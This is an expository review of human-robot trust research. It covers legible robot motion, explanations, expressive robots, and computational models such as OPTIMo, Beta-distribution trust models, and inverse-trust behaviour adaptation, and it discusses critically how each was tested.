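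Without a limit, the formula can produce extremely wide swings. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be, and tested the limit by showing 297 people a moving dot with one of seven degrees of exaggeration. People identified the dot's goal sooner as the exaggeration increased, but only up to a moderate level. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They did better with moderate exaggeration than with none or with the most extreme version, which led more of them to suspect that the dot was heading for neither goal.

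A bigger difficulty is that people disagree about what an efficient robot would do. In another experiment, legible paths helped people guess the goal earlier, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. With a two-armed robot called HERB, people did not find the path designed to be predictable any more expected than the legible one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five newcomers how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the neighbouring object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. To be predictable, a robot therefore has to learn what its particular teammate expects, much as it has to learn how much that teammate cares about speed or distance.

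How a robot's movement looks to a teammate also depends on where the teammate is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that the earlier planners were designed for an observer who could see the robot's exact position at every moment. A real person watches from one place, and a wide swing can look like a straight line from the wrong angle.

### Whether clearer movement earns trust

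Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested these movements in a shared task in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three "programs", which moved the robot predictably, legibly or functionally. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. With all three programs, the robot picked up the same cups in the same order and every reach took equally long, so it did its own part of the job equally well.

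People still trusted the functional robot significantly less than the other two. Its arm twisted and sometimes seemed to be heading for the wrong cup. One participant said it "tricked me", and others thought it was searching or choosing at random. This is good evidence that movement alone can lower trust, although the size of the effect probably isn't typical, because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one.

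When the cups were close together, people recognised the robot's choice 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Twelve preferred it overall. But their trust ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Neither did the total time to complete the order, partly because some people guessed correctly and then looked back at the robot to check. Confusing movement reduced trust, but making clear movement clearer had no measurable effect on it. With 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a small gain.

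People also misremembered what they would have expected. They tended to rate the legible movement as slightly more predictable than the direct path, which some called inefficient. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not have to coordinate with the robot chose which movement matched their expectations, and about 70% of their choices favoured the direct path. People seem to come to think of a movement as natural when it makes their job easier. Questionnaires about predictability may therefore partly measure how well the work went.

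In a more recent study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), legible movement did not significantly improve people's ability to tell whether a robot they were supervising was about to fail. The 60 participants watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and could push the arm to correct it whenever they liked. Each combination of movement type and robot competence had only ten participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

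People corrected the robot more readily when it was more competent. When it was going to succeed 75% of the time, they made unnecessary corrections on 10% of the placements it would have got right, compared with 2% when it was going to succeed only 25% of the time. They also missed only 3% of the good robot's failures, compared with 11% of the bad robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. The participants also believed that the robot was learning from them, so some of the extra corrections may have been attempts to teach a robot that showed promise. Under either explanation, a correction in this task was not a sign of low trust.

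The evidence on shared control has a similar gap. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people steered a robot arm together with its own software, with and without legible movement. They reported how intuitive the robot was and how well they had worked with it, but these answers don't show whether they would depend on it.

### Speed, smoothness and distance

Engineers often say that a robot's speed and smoothness affect trust. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses several such indicators, including how closely the robot's speed matches the person's, because earlier studies linked synchronised movement with trust. It also uses jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. Movements with little jerk resemble those of a human arm, while jerky ones look erratic and are harder to predict.

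It also uses the curvature of the path as a measure of legibility, which is riskier. A curve helps an observer only if it bends away from the goals the robot isn't pursuing. In the tea experiment, the arm that people found hardest to read also took a winding path, and three of them described its movements as exaggerated. A robot that measured its own legibility by curvature alone could rate confusing movements as legible.

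Distance matters partly because of reflexes. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that a fast approach at close range can startle people. Someone may flinch at a robot they trust completely, so a flinch is weak evidence about trust, but a person who keeps flinching probably won't want to work there for long. In the tea experiment, some participants leaned back or reached around the functional arm, but they complained mainly about being unable to coordinate with it, not about feeling unsafe. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made people trust the robot too much.

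A robot can also adjust its path to the person beside it. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) found that this made teamwork more fluent and workers more satisfied. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, but people would probably rather depend on a robot that keeps out of their way.

None of this gives a speed or distance that suits every teammate. The hurried operator would lose patience with a robot that moved slowly around obstacles to suit the cautious operator. Both would probably want the robot to move smoothly, though.

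The best kind of movement also depends on how sure the robot is of its plan. Legible movement commits to a goal early, so a robot that then changes its plan will have given its teammate a clear but false signal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that they give way or ask when movement cannot resolve the ambiguity. Explicable plans, which match what a person expects of a whole task, involve a similar choice between clarity and efficiency.

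### Explaining a recommendation

A robot's movement can show which cup it is reaching for, but the robot has to explain why it judged a building safe to enter. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill tested explanations that a robot generated automatically from its decision-making. In their online simulation, the robot scouted buildings and advised a human teammate on whether to put on protective gear before going in. Explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance, but the results depended on the content of the explanation.

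Trust and performance need not rise together like this. A robot might advise on 100 buildings and be right about 80 of them. If all its advice sounds the same, a person who always follows it will make 20 mistakes. But the robot could also report how confident it is. Suppose it reports high confidence for 70 buildings and is right about 67 of them, and reports low confidence for the other 30 and is right about 13. If the person follows the high-confidence advice and carefully checks the other 30 buildings, the number of mistakes falls from 20 to 3, though the person has to make 30 checks.

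If a robot instead gave an equally convincing reason for every recommendation, people might follow it more often, but they would be no better at spotting the 20 bad recommendations. To improve decisions, explanations have to sound different when the robot is likely to be wrong. Such explanations will sometimes lower trust, which would count as a failure in an evaluation that only measures whether trust rose. That evaluation would also miss effects like that of the confidence display in Desai and colleagues' driving experiment, which changed people's reliance but not their trust.

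This matters more when robots talk using language models, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. The robot in the next experiment used one, and it could not determine the right answer for half of its work.

### Responding to the person

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared two ways for a robot to behave in conversation. Participants had to find a missing laboratory robot with the help of Misty, a small mobile robot that spoke and listened. They first had to pick a culprit from 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. Misty knew the answer, so nobody could solve this part without its help. They then searched technical logs to find out where the missing robot was. Misty could not see the logs and could offer only general advice from its language model.

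The neutral version answered questions and, after a long silence, said it was ready for the next one. The responsive version tried to detect hesitation or frustration and offered encouragement, clarification or a suggestion without being asked. Unusually for this field, no hidden person controlled either version, so participants had to cope with real delays and misheard speech.

Heron and Lau tested 29 people. In five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of the exchanges, and they excluded those sessions from the main analysis. They used two trust questionnaires, one mostly about the experience of working with the robot and the other, adapted from Schaefer's scale, mostly about how well the robot worked.

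| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced, out of 100 | 39 | 67 |
| Trust in how well it worked, out of 100 | 59 | 77 |
| Overall accuracy on the puzzles | 60% | 66% |
| People who found the culprit | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |
| Exchanges with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Exchanges with unhelpful contributions | 8% | 2% |
| Exchanges in which the robot reasoned about the problem | 12% | 37% |
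| Exchanges with encouragement | 0% | 36% |
| Exchanges with empathy | 0% | 13% |

The gaps in trust are large, but accuracy did not reliably differ. Heron and Lau conclude that people judged the robot more by the quality of the interaction than by the results. They may be right, but the experiment is too small to show that the two robots were equally useful. On the one puzzle that required the robot's help, people with the responsive version succeeded about twice as often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.10) but could just as well be real. The responsive robot also gave more useful guidance, so people would have had good reason to trust it more even if it had never said anything kind.

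The responsive robot differed from the neutral one in several behaviours at once, so it is hard to tell which of them affected trust. Trust correlated with how often the robot expressed empathy (r = 0.53 on one questionnaire and 0.65 on the other). But the neutral robot never expressed any, so the correlation may only reflect which robot each person met. The responsive robot also reasoned aloud three times as often, which may explain some of its advantage. Speed can't explain the result, because the responsive robot was slower to reply.

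The result also depends on excluding the five failed sessions. Without them, and after adjusting for people's attitudes to robots and fluency in English, Heron and Lau estimated that responsiveness added about 15 points to experienced trust and 13 to trust in how well the robot worked. With all 29 people included, both estimates fell to about 7 points, with plausible ranges from about −2 to 16 or 17. Excluding the failed sessions is defensible if the question is what responsiveness does when it works, since a robot can't respond to someone it can't understand. But the way a robot talks might itself affect how often conversation breaks down, and the exclusions could then make the responsive version look better than it is. The estimate for all 29 people is probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to buy such a robot.

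The additional trust was plausibly deserved in the first puzzle, where Misty had the answers. This is less clear for the second, where the responsive group did better at naming the building and the floor but worse at naming the zone, and none of these differences was significant. A robot that says "we can figure this out together" when it cannot see the evidence may well be encouraging people to depend on it too much. Heron and Lau measured trust only once, after both puzzles, so we can't tell from their scores whether people trusted Misty less on the second one.

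### Nods, gestures and eye contact

A robot can be expressive without being any more helpful. A team led from Drexel University studied the effect of expressiveness alone in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (*Science Robotics*, 2026). Fifty men talked with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" with one group, but stayed still while speaking the same script to the other. A hidden person operated the robot in both cases.

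Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper, in which they chatted and then made decisions together. For instance, the man picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. The researchers recorded how often he changed his mind, asked him about his trust, measured activity at the front of his brain and tested his saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

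The robot Pepper's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half once it began making errors, and their trust in it dropped sharply. Accounts of the study differ on whether the expressive robot lost more. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further when the robot was expressive. But four of the researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. Their headline makes the stronger claim that a friendlier robot loses trust faster, but the text is the better guide to what they found.

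When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions of people's brains, one that monitors broken expectations and one involved in working out what others intend. The more closely these regions worked together, the more oxytocin people had, and those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took less of its advice. The researchers did not find this pattern in the group with the motionless robot. They infer that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's as a technical fault.

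This explanation is tentative. The chain comes from exploratory analyses of correlations, with only about 25 men in each group, so it does not establish that one step caused the next. The analyses suggest that when an expressive robot fails, people's loss of trust is more closely tied to what they then do than it is with a motionless robot, where the two were only loosely linked. They don't show that the expressive robot lost more influence overall.

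Another problem is that the errors always came in the third session, and no group had a third session without them, so some of the lost influence may be due to boredom or tiredness after two hours of talking to a robot. The order of sessions can also matter in itself. *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), the dissertation of the study's lead author, also reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot on four consecutive days. Those who started with an error-prone robot and switched to a reliable one reported better rapport after the switch.

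The participants were all young men, and Pepper was the only robot. The researchers say they still need to test women, other cultures and other designs. The hidden operator kept the two versions comparable, but also meant that the robot failed only when scripted to. It remains unknown how people would react to an expressive robot whose own software keeps mishearing them, as Misty's did.

Pepper's loss of influence was the right outcome in this experiment, because its arguments had become illogical and a person with calibrated trust would have stopped following them. If gestures and nods had protected its influence, as designers have often hoped, people would have followed bad advice.

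Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes an earlier study with BERT2, a humanoid assistant, which found that people were likely to be more satisfied with an expressive, communicative robot, and to trust it more, even if it made mistakes. BERT2's expressiveness included communicating with people as well as looking lively, whereas both versions of Pepper said the same things, so the two studies tested slightly different qualities. The BERT2 study also found that people may lie to a robot with human traits to avoid hurting its feelings. People willing to do that might also give the robot a generous score on a trust questionnaire, so studies of expressive robots especially need to record whether people take the robot's advice.

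## How a robot estimates whether a teammate trusts it

The robot on the town drive needs some sign that the cautious operator's trust is falling before it can adapt to her. It can't observe her trust directly, and asking about it after every street would interrupt her work, so it has to infer her trust from what she does, and perhaps from her gaze or pulse. Floyd and colleagues call the result an inverse trust estimate, because the robot estimates a person's trust in it instead of its own trust in the person.

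### What a robot can observe

Every sign of trust or distrust has other possible causes.

| What the robot observes | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She stops the robot or takes over | Low trust | Her orders have changed, or she likes to drive |
| She follows its advice | High trust | She would have done the same without it |
| She stops watching it | High trust | Another job needs her attention |
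| Her gaze stays on it | Low trust | She is coordinating her work with it |
| She leans back or steps away | Low trust | It startled her, or she needs more room |
| Her pulse or sweating increases | Low trust | The work is hard, or the room is hot |

A robot can still learn about a teammate's trust from interventions. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), 21 roboticists supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over the steering at any time, and they rated their trust after each short session. Their ratings were much more closely related to how often they had taken over than to the drone's own record of its failures. However, when the participants repeated the same routes, they took over about as often as before but gave different trust ratings. The simplest estimators, which only count interventions, would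 have missed that change.

Advice is harder to interpret, because people often accept advice they already agree with. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, put this into a formula for a search mission in which a robot advises a person on whether to send an armoured robot into a building first:

chance of accepting = trust + (1 − trust) × chance of choosing the same thing anyway

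Suppose a cautious searcher would send the armoured robot 90% of the time without any advice. The formula gives these chances that she follows the advice:

| Advice | If her trust is 0.2 | If her trust is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the armoured robot | 92% | 98% |
| Go straight in | 28% | 82% |

When a robot recommends what a teammate would have chosen anyway, she will almost certainly follow the advice whether she trusts the robot or not, so the robot learns very little about her trust. It learns much more when it recommends something she wouldn't have chosen. The robot therefore needs to know something about her priorities to interpret her decisions.

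How closely a person monitors a robot is also an ambiguous sign of trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a robot that was collecting objects while they also tracked a target on a screen. A supervisor may look away from the robot because she trusts it or because the target has started to move. The robot can only tell which if it also knows what the tracking task demands.

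### OPTIMo: inferring trust from performance and interventions

Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It combines evidence from the robot's performance, which tends to change trust, with evidence from the supervisor's behaviour, which tends to reveal it. Earlier models had mostly used the two separately.

To estimate trust, OPTIMo divides the work into short windows, typically three seconds long. For each window, it records how well the robot performed, whether the supervisor took over, and whether there was an outside reason to take over, such as a new route. Supervisors can also press a button to report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and they occasionally give a full trust rating.

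The model treats trust as a hidden state, a number between 0 and 1 that the robot can't observe directly. It divides this range into 300 levels and keeps a probability for each. All levels start out equally likely because Xu's participants said they found it hard to rate a robot they had never worked with.

**Update.** The model first predicts how the robot's performance will have changed the supervisor's trust. For one participant in the drone study, Xu fitted this formula, in which performance is 1 when the robot works well and 0 when it fails:

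change in trust = −0.0089 + 0.0153 × performance + 0.0029 × change in performance

While the robot works well, this person's trust rises by 0.0064 every three seconds. The first three seconds of a failure lower it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds lower it by 0.0089. When the robot recovers, the first three seconds of good work raise trust by 0.0093, and the rate then returns to 0.0064. Making up for a three-second failure takes a little over four seconds of good work. The model spreads the probabilities out slightly because people's trust doesn't follow the formula exactly.

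It then checks the prediction against what the supervisor did. According to the fitted model, this participant was 99.6% likely to take over in any window if his trust was steady at 0.80, but only 0.4% likely if it was steady at 0.87. If the robot considers these two levels equally likely and he takes over, the probability that his trust is at 0.80 rises from 50% to 99.6%. But if the route has just changed, he would almost certainly take over at either level, so the probability stays at 50%. A robot that simply counted interventions would treat the two cases alike.

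OPTIMo outputs a probability for every level of trust, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. The probabilities can have two peaks, for instance if the robot keeps failing while an inattentive supervisor keeps reporting that his trust has risen. During the mission, OPTIMo uses only past evidence, but afterwards it can use later events to revise its earlier estimates.

To test OPTIMo, Xu fitted a separate version to each participant's first five sessions and used it to predict their ratings in the next five. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three-second windows and 0.12 with one window per session. Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 time-series model, which predicts trust from recent performance and faults, had an error of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person using similar information. A version of their model fitted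 to everyone's pooled data did slightly better than OPTIMo with three-second windows, with an error of 0.14, but it also used an outside measure of the drone's performance, which a robot in the field would seldom have.

OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants. Each person gave only five ratings, so the test could easily have missed real correlations. But a low average error doesn't show that the model can track changes in a particular person's trust. The participant in the example went from almost never taking over to almost always taking over across a span of 0.07 on the trust scale, while the model's typical error in predicting his ratings was 0.09. A robot should probably rely more on whether the estimate is rising or falling than on its exact value.

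OPTIMo also depends on people reporting their trust. The gamepad vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt participants to report any change, and the model used these reports in the test too. Several participants said they had accidentally pressed the wrong button. Pressing a button is quicker than filling in a questionnaire, but it still interrupts the work.

Other systems also infer trust as a hidden quantity, including the table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018).

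### The Beta-distribution model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler model that doesn't need to observe the person's behaviour at all. It keeps two running totals, alpha for good experiences with the robot and beta for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount to alpha, and each failure adds a fixed amount to beta. The totals define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is, and the model predicts the average of that curve:

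predicted trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

Suppose an operator starts with an alpha of 6 and a beta of 4, and for her each success adds 1 to alpha and each failure adds 3 to beta.

| Event | Alpha | Beta | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| The robot succeeds | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| The robot then fails | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |

The failure lowers her trust by more than three times as much as the success raised it. Each success or failure changes her trust less as she gains experience with the robot. If the totals were 60 and 40, her trust would again be 0.60, but a failure would lower it only to 0.58. This reproduces the finding that people's trust in a robot stabilizes as they get to know it. OPTIMo doesn't reproduce this finding, because the same performance always changes its predicted trust by the same amount.

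The model also predicts where her trust will settle. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time and failures count three times as much as successes, her trust will end up near 0.75, compared with 0.90 if both counted equally. The lower figure isn't necessarily undertrust, because a failure may harm her three times as much as a success helps her.

The robot has to estimate the two starting totals and the two weights for each person. It begins with a prior, a set of assumptions based on people who have already worked with it, and adjusts its estimates whenever the new person reports their trust. Guo and Yang tested this on data from 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings of possible threats. The warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, they built the prior from the other 38 people's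 data, then gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

The Beta model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, the data did not include interventions, so Guo and Yang had to run OPTIMo without the evidence that distinguishes it from the other models. The result shows that the Beta model makes better use of the robot's record of successes and failures, but not that it would beat the full version of OPTIMo.

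The ratings also contributed a lot to this accuracy. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th trial. A demanding test would be to compare these estimates with those of a robot that assumed the person's trust had not changed since their last rating. This crude method might do quite well, because most people's trust levelled off after the early trials.

The Beta model assumes that the robot's ability stays the same and that the robot knows immediately whether it succeeded. Neither is true of every robot. If an engineer fixes the robot's steering after 1,000 drives, the totals will be so large that predicted trust barely changes, even if the operator has heard about the repair and feels quite differently about the robot.

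People also learn about robots from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams with several people and several robots. When a colleague reports how much they trust a robot, the model compares that with the listener's own trust and adjusts the listener's totals. It could therefore predict that an operator will lose trust in a robot she has never seen fail. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly, which seems reasonable in a small team with a shared goal.

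### Why one average model fits some people badly

Guo and Yang's model predicted trust well for most of the 39 participants. The exceptions were four people who reported very low trust almost throughout, and others whose trust swung up and down without settling. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) looked for the same patterns in a new experiment, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. Forty-five people searched 100 simulated houses with a drone that advised them on whether to send an armoured vehicle in first. The vehicle protected a soldier but took about ten seconds to deploy. Participants rated their trust after every house.

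The researchers sorted people by how well the Beta model predicted their trust and by how high that trust was on average. They found three groups:

- **Bayesian decision makers** had fairly high trust that rose and fell with the drone's performance, much as the model predicted.
- **Disbelievers** had low trust, which the model also predicted well.
- **Oscillators** had trust that changed quickly and was hard to predict.

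A single average model predicts trust poorly for disbelievers and oscillators, for different reasons. Suppose the model starts everyone with totals of 6 and 4 and adds 1 for each success. After ten successes, it predicts a trust of 0.80. That could be far too high for a disbeliever, so a robot using this estimate might not support her when she is about to switch it off. Fitting the model's four numbers to her own ratings largely solves the problem. Oscillators remain hard to predict even with a personalised model, so Bhat and colleagues conclude that different types of people may need different models.

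An oscillator may have good reasons for changing her trust. Bhat and colleagues counted the drone's advice as a success if following it gave a better result than ignoring it, using a score that combined the soldier's health with the time taken. The score wasn't adjusted for how much each person cared about health and time. Someone who gave time much more weight than it had in the score would consider some of the successes failures, and her trust might fall just when the model predicted it would rise. This might also help explain why the typical error, 0.127, was larger than in Guo and Yang's study, though the two tasks differed in many other ways.

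A robot would benefit from knowing a person's type before they start work. In a questionnaire completed before the task, disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups did. They were also less extroverted than oscillators. The link with expectations is plausible and would be easy to use, since a robot could start with a lower trust estimate for anyone who expects little of it. But the researchers compared eight traits in only 45 people, so the link with extroversion in particular could be a coincidence. Oscillators also reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers, but they were asked after the task, so the frustration may have caused their swings in trust or resulted from them.

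### Whether trust in one task carries over to another

OPTIMo and the Beta model both use a single number for trust, which is a problem for a robot with several jobs. If the driving robot also maps buildings, an operator who has only watched it drive may have little idea whether to trust its maps. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) tested how far trust carries over from one task to another. Thirty-two people watched a real robot pick up household objects or move around a room, and a self-driving car park or negotiate traffic in virtual reality. In each setting, they saw two successes or two failures at similar tasks. Before and after watching, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do other tasks.

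In the household setting, people's trust in the robot to do a new task differed from their trust in it to do the task they had just seen by an average of 0.28 points if the tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points if they were not. Seeing the robot work also changed trust more for similar tasks, though it had some effect on all of them. Success at a hard task raised trust for easy tasks more than success at an easy task raised it for hard ones. For example, someone who has seen a car park itself between two others will probably trust it to park with no other cars around, but not the other way round. Failure at an easy task seemed to lower trust for hard tasks more than the reverse, but this result was not statistically significant.

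Participants also answered Muir's questionnaire about their overall trust in the robot. Their scores had correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the ones they had seen, but only 0.5 to 0.6 on tasks of a different kind. A single trust score may therefore be good enough for a robot with one job, but it will often mislead a robot with several.

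Soh and colleagues used these results to build models that predict trust separately for each task. The models convert a short description, such as "a glass cup", into numbers that reflect how people use those words. They learn a map that places two tasks close together if people who trust the robot with one tend to trust it with the other. When the robot succeeds at a task, predicted trust rises most for the tasks nearest to it on the map. The best version combined a rational rule for learning from evidence with a neural network that corrected for the ways people depart from that rule.

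The researchers tested the models on people whose data they had left out, and then on tasks they had left out. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people: household | New people: driving | New tasks: household | New tasks: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trust for each task (best version) | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| One trust score, updated much as in OPTIMo | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
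| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

Treating tasks separately reduced the error by 13% to 17% for new people and by 20% to 27% for new tasks. The remaining error is about one point on the seven-point scale. That is quite good for predictions made without asking the new person anything, but the error may be too large to tell a mildly confident person from a mildly doubtful one.

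The new tasks were also similar to ones the model had learned from. When the researchers left picking up a lemon out of the training data, for instance, the model had still learned from picking up an apple. Relying on the wording of a task can also produce implausible predictions. After a robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one version of the model predicted a trust of 0.61 that it could pick up a banana, which seems sensible, but a trust of 0.83 that it could "navigate to the moon". The description resembled other navigation tasks, and the model had no information about what is physically possible.

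### Gaze, heart rate and skin

Sensors can collect evidence of a person's trust continuously without asking her anything, even when she has no reason to intervene. Webb and Hunt report that trust in an autonomous agent has been linked to several features of people's gaze, including how long they look at one place, how wide their pupils are and how open their eyes are. But measuring these usually requires people to wear sensors, which a rescue team formed in an emergency may not have. Pupils also widen in dim light and during mental effort, both of which are likely inside a damaged building.

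*PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent results. Thirty people took turns with a robotic arm to build structures out of ten blocks, steering the arm by keyboard on their own turns. Sensors recorded their heart activity, sweat and shoulder muscle tension. Cameras measured how far each block was off centre, which gave a running score for how likely the structure was to collapse. After each block, participants answered Muir's questionnaire, and a model learned to predict whether their trust was low, medium or high.

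| Evidence used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Muscle tension | 70.4% |
| Stability of the structure | 73.1% |
| Heart activity | 77.1% |
| Skin | 77.3% |
| All three body sensors | 78.5% |
| Body sensors and stability | 81.1% |

The full model was right 74.3% of the time with seven levels of trust instead of three. A skin sensor alone came within four percentage points of the full model, and the cameras, which require no wearable sensors, came within eight.

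It isn't clear that the sensors were detecting trust. Guo and colleagues gave participants three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, people watched the blocks directly, and in the hardest they saw only inverted camera images. Trust and mental workload were both lowest in the easiest condition and highest in the hardest. Perhaps people who struggled with the inverted images were more impressed by a robot that handled the task well. But workload also affects the heart and skin, so a model could score well by detecting workload and learning that trust was usually higher when workload was. In a task where people worked hardest because the robot kept failing, that model would predict high trust when trust was low. Testing this would require an experiment that varied the robot's reliability and the person's workload separately.

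Guo and colleagues point out that people's bodies also respond differently. A given heart rate may be normal for one person and a sign of stress in another. The researchers included the stability score partly because it means the same thing for everyone.

Other studies use different combinations of sensors. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction* (Garcia Cardenas and Tapus, 2025) combined blink rate, skin response, facial temperature and performance, measured while people controlled a robot remotely, with or without spoken guidance from an AI. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses movement instead, which is more practical where people can't wear sensors.

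### New teammates, longer periods and different priorities

A robot that joins a new team will not have past trust ratings from every teammate. Xu trained OPTIMo on people's earlier sessions and tested it only on the same people's later sessions, so his results don't show how well it would work with a stranger. The Beta model can start with a stranger, but Guo and Yang gave it ten ratings from each new person before testing it. Using 40 ratings instead reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068, so a short initial set of ratings seems to be enough if the person also reports their trust now and then. Soh and colleagues' models need no ratings from a new person, but the people in their tests watched the robot do only two tasks and never had to depend on it.

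Most of these experiments also lasted about an hour or less, and trust may change differently over weeks. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed 53 people for several weeks as they searched images with advice from an AI system. Its best model, tested on data not used in training, explained about 65% of the variation in reported trust. This suggests that trust stays fairly predictable beyond one session, though the adviser was not a robot and people often learned only later whether its advice had been right.

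All these models learn to predict people's answers to questions about trust, so they share the weaknesses of those questions. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on Muir's questionnaire, and Soh and colleagues trained theirs on ratings of whether the robot could do a particular task. A robot using such a model might not detect that a teammate considers it competent but dishonest.

If the driving robot counts every arrival without a collision as a success, the Beta model will raise its estimate of the cautious operator's trust after each fast drive, even as her real trust falls. OPTIMo would probably correct the estimate once she started taking over. But that estimate still wouldn't show whether she wanted the robot to slow down, keep further from the obstacles or take another street.

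## How a robot searches for behaviour its operator will accept

In 2014, Michael Floyd, Michael Drinkwater and David Aha published a method that lets a robot respond to interruptions without knowing the reason for them. The robot keeps changing how it does the job until its operator lets it finish. Floyd and Aha were still extending the method in 2017. It is much cruder than OPTIMo or the Beta-distribution model, since it doesn't estimate how much the operator trusts the robot, only whether her trust seems to be rising or falling. It also doesn't try to work out her priorities. But it needs no trust ratings, sensors or demonstrations of the task, which suits a military or rescue team with no time for them.

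### Scoring completed and interrupted commands

The robot keeps a running score for its current behaviour. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, count each completed command as +1, and each command that fails or that the operator interrupts as −1. The robot multiplies each result by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

score = sum of (weight × result)

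The weight reflects how much the event should matter. Interrupting the robot for being slow would probably get a lower weight than interrupting it for injuring somebody. The researchers adapted the score from a measure of warnings and takeovers that Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues proposed in 2012 in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*. That measure could show trust falling but not rising, so the researchers added the points for completed commands.

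If the score reaches +5, the robot keeps the behaviour for that task. If it reaches −5, the robot changes its behaviour and starts a new score from zero. Between those values, it continues the same behaviour and keeps updating the score. Suppose the robot drives fast and close to obstacles for the cautious operator, with a weight of 0.5 for interruptions caused by slowness and 1 for everything else.

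| Drive | What happens | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It arrives without trouble | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | It hits a kerb and she stops it | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | It hits a wall and she stops it | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | It hesitates at a junction and she stops it | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 to 8 | It hits something on every drive and she stops it | −1 each | −5.5 |

After the eighth drive, the score has passed −5 and the robot tries something else.

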